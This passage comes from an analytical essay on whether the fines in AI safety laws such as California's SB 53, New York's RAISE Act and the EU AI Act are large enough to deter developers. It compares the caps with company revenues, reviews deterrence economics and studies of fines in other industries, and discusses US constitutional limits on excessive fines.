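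The law can avoid this problem by penalising the dangerous act instead of the disaster. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a regulator can penalise a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank or wait until the tank leaks. The penalty for using the tank can be much smaller, because the expected harm from one substandard tank is less than the harm from an actual leak. In the trillion-dollar example, the right penalty for operating without the safeguard is $4 billion if the chance of detection is 25 percent, which the company can pay. The caps in the table are far below that amount, although the EU's 3 percent cap would reach it for a company with more than $133 billion in turnover.

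### The caps as a share of revenue

The first column below shows a company just large enough for the state penalties to apply. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. That figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the company earned less over the full year. In September 2026, Axios reported recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, but its sources were anonymous, so the third column is uncertain. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025.

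| | Smallest large developer | OpenAI, stated | OpenAI, reported | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $20 billion | $70 billion | $400 billion |
| $1 million (SB 53; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.0014% | 0.00025% |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.6% | 0.015% | 0.0043% | 0.00075% |
| $10 million (RAISE Act as first signed) | 2% | 0.05% | 0.014% | 0.0025% |
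| $100 million (SB 1047, $1 billion of compute) | 20% | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.025% |
| EU AI Act | About 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Time it takes to earn $1 million | 17.5 hours | 26 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 79 seconds |

These figures are shares of revenue, so they may understate the effect of a penalty on a company that loses money. That doesn't change the comparison between columns, in which $1 million is 800 times as large a share of revenue for the smallest company as for Alphabet. Multiple violations would raise every figure in proportion, except those in the EU row.

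Turnover, like training cost, is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. A conglomerate that earns nearly all its money from advertising could face a maximum penalty of $12 billion over a model few people use, while a start-up with a more dangerous model and no sales would face a maximum of €15 million.

### Is one million dollars enough?

Judges can impose small penalties for minor violations under any cap, but only a high cap lets them impose large penalties for serious ones. A developer that ignores its framework, for example, may have done something much worse than file late. One argument for low caps is that these laws mostly punish failures of disclosure, and that a company afraid of an enormous penalty for paperwork may hire lawyers instead of safety researchers. This is a good argument for keeping penalties small in minor cases, which doesn't require a low cap.

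They can also argue that a judgment costs far more than the penalty, since customers and investors may leave a company that a court has found unsafe. Research on other industries supports this for some violations and not for others. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied American companies caught misstating their accounts, and estimated that the damage to their reputations cost shareholders more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that had broken environmental laws, and found that their market value fell by about as much as their legal costs, so damage to reputation added almost nothing.

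The likely explanation is that investors and customers avoid a company that cheats them, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. A developer that misleads its business customers about safety might suffer as the accounting fraudsters did. One that takes a small risk of helping to start an epidemic looks more like the polluter, so deterrence has to come mostly from the penalty.

The suit against OpenAI also raises the concern that penalties discourage candour, which is harder to dismiss. The economists Louis Kaplow and Shavell gave a partial answer in 1994. They showed that the state can offer violators who report themselves a penalty slightly below what they would otherwise expect to pay. With an $80 million fine and a 25 percent chance of detection, the reduced penalty would be just under $20 million. The company would then prefer to report, and breaking the rule would be almost as unattractive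 as before. The cap must be high for this to work, because a company won't report itself to save a few thousand dollars. The discount also does nothing about a company that avoids learning what its agents have done.

The main argument for higher caps is that a large company can treat $1 million as a cost of business. Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025), a New York law firm, called the stakes under the RAISE Act "modest," which seems to overstate them for the largest developers. The firm also reported that the governor had pressed for much lower penalties.

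### Do larger fines change conduct?

There are no data yet on how AI developers respond to penalties. In environmental law, larger fines seem to deter violations, but less than their size would suggest. Sarah Stafford (2002) found that after the EPA raised its penalties for hazardous waste violations in 1991, in some cases nearly tenfold, violations fell, but by a much smaller proportion.

Whether regulators impose fines may matter more than the size of the cap. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine against a pulp or paper mill cut water pollution violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills, which apparently concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other nonmonetary sanctions had no measurable effect. If the same holds for AI, California's first penalty under SB 53 might deter more than a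 higher cap that has never been used. But it may not hold, because a state with hundreds of paper mills differs from an industry with a handful of large developers, where everyone will know how much the first case cost.

Very small fines can even increase the behaviour they penalise. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began charging parents about $3 for collecting a child late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the charge. The parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they paid for rather than an imposition on the staff. The study is weak evidence about AI developers, since a company with a compliance department may not respond as parents do, but a manager who compares a $1 million penalty with a launch date is treating the penalty as a price, much as the parents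 seem to have done.

A large fine doesn't always lower a company's share price. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year and three times the share that Article 101 allows. Its shares rose slightly on the day the press reported the settlement, because investors had expected a penalty of that size and were glad to have the matter settled. The rise shows that a company can absorb a fine of 9 percent of its revenue, but not whether the prospect of the fine had changed Facebook's conduct.

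### The constitutional limit on fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and California's constitution has a similar clause. The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerns a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, although the law required him to declare sums above $10,000. The government sought to confiscate the full amount. Taking the money out of the country was otherwise legal, and the trial judge found that he needed it to pay a lawful debt.

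The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. Bajakajian had committed only a reporting offense, the sentencing guidelines capped his fine at $5,000, and the government had lost only the information that the cash was leaving.

A developer that filed a harmless report late would cite this case. The attorney general could answer that late reports harm the regulatory system, as the EPA's policy assumes, but that argument works only if the delay kept officials from doing something useful.

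The California Supreme Court applied *Bajakajian* to civil penalties in *People v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005). The tobacco company had given away cigarettes at public events, and the trial court had imposed a penalty of about $14.8 million. The justices agreed that the giveaways were illegal but sent the case back for a decision on whether the penalty was excessive. They named four considerations: how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compared with the harm, what penalties similar statutes impose, and whether the defendant could pay.

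Large developers will rarely win on the last consideration, and a company that knowingly released a dangerous model would do badly on the first. Comparisons with similar statutes may help their case a little more. California's antitrust law also caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*, although it directs the court or jury to weigh the seriousness, number, persistence and duration of the violations. A developer could argue that California normally considers $1 million enough for serious corporate misconduct. The $302 million that Johnson & Johnson had to pay shows that totals can be far higher when there are many violations.

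The comparison with harm is the hardest to reconcile with the economists' formula. Under *R.J. Reynolds*, judges compare the penalty with the harm, not with the harm divided by the chance of detection. For the skipped test, a penalty of $80 million is four times the expected harm, which a court might accept if the company acted deliberately. If the state catches only one violator in a hundred, the formula gives a penalty of $2 billion, a hundred times the expected harm, in a case where nobody was hurt. A judge could well find that grossly disproportional. The state would then have to deter such violations by detecting more of them, however high the legislature had set the cap.
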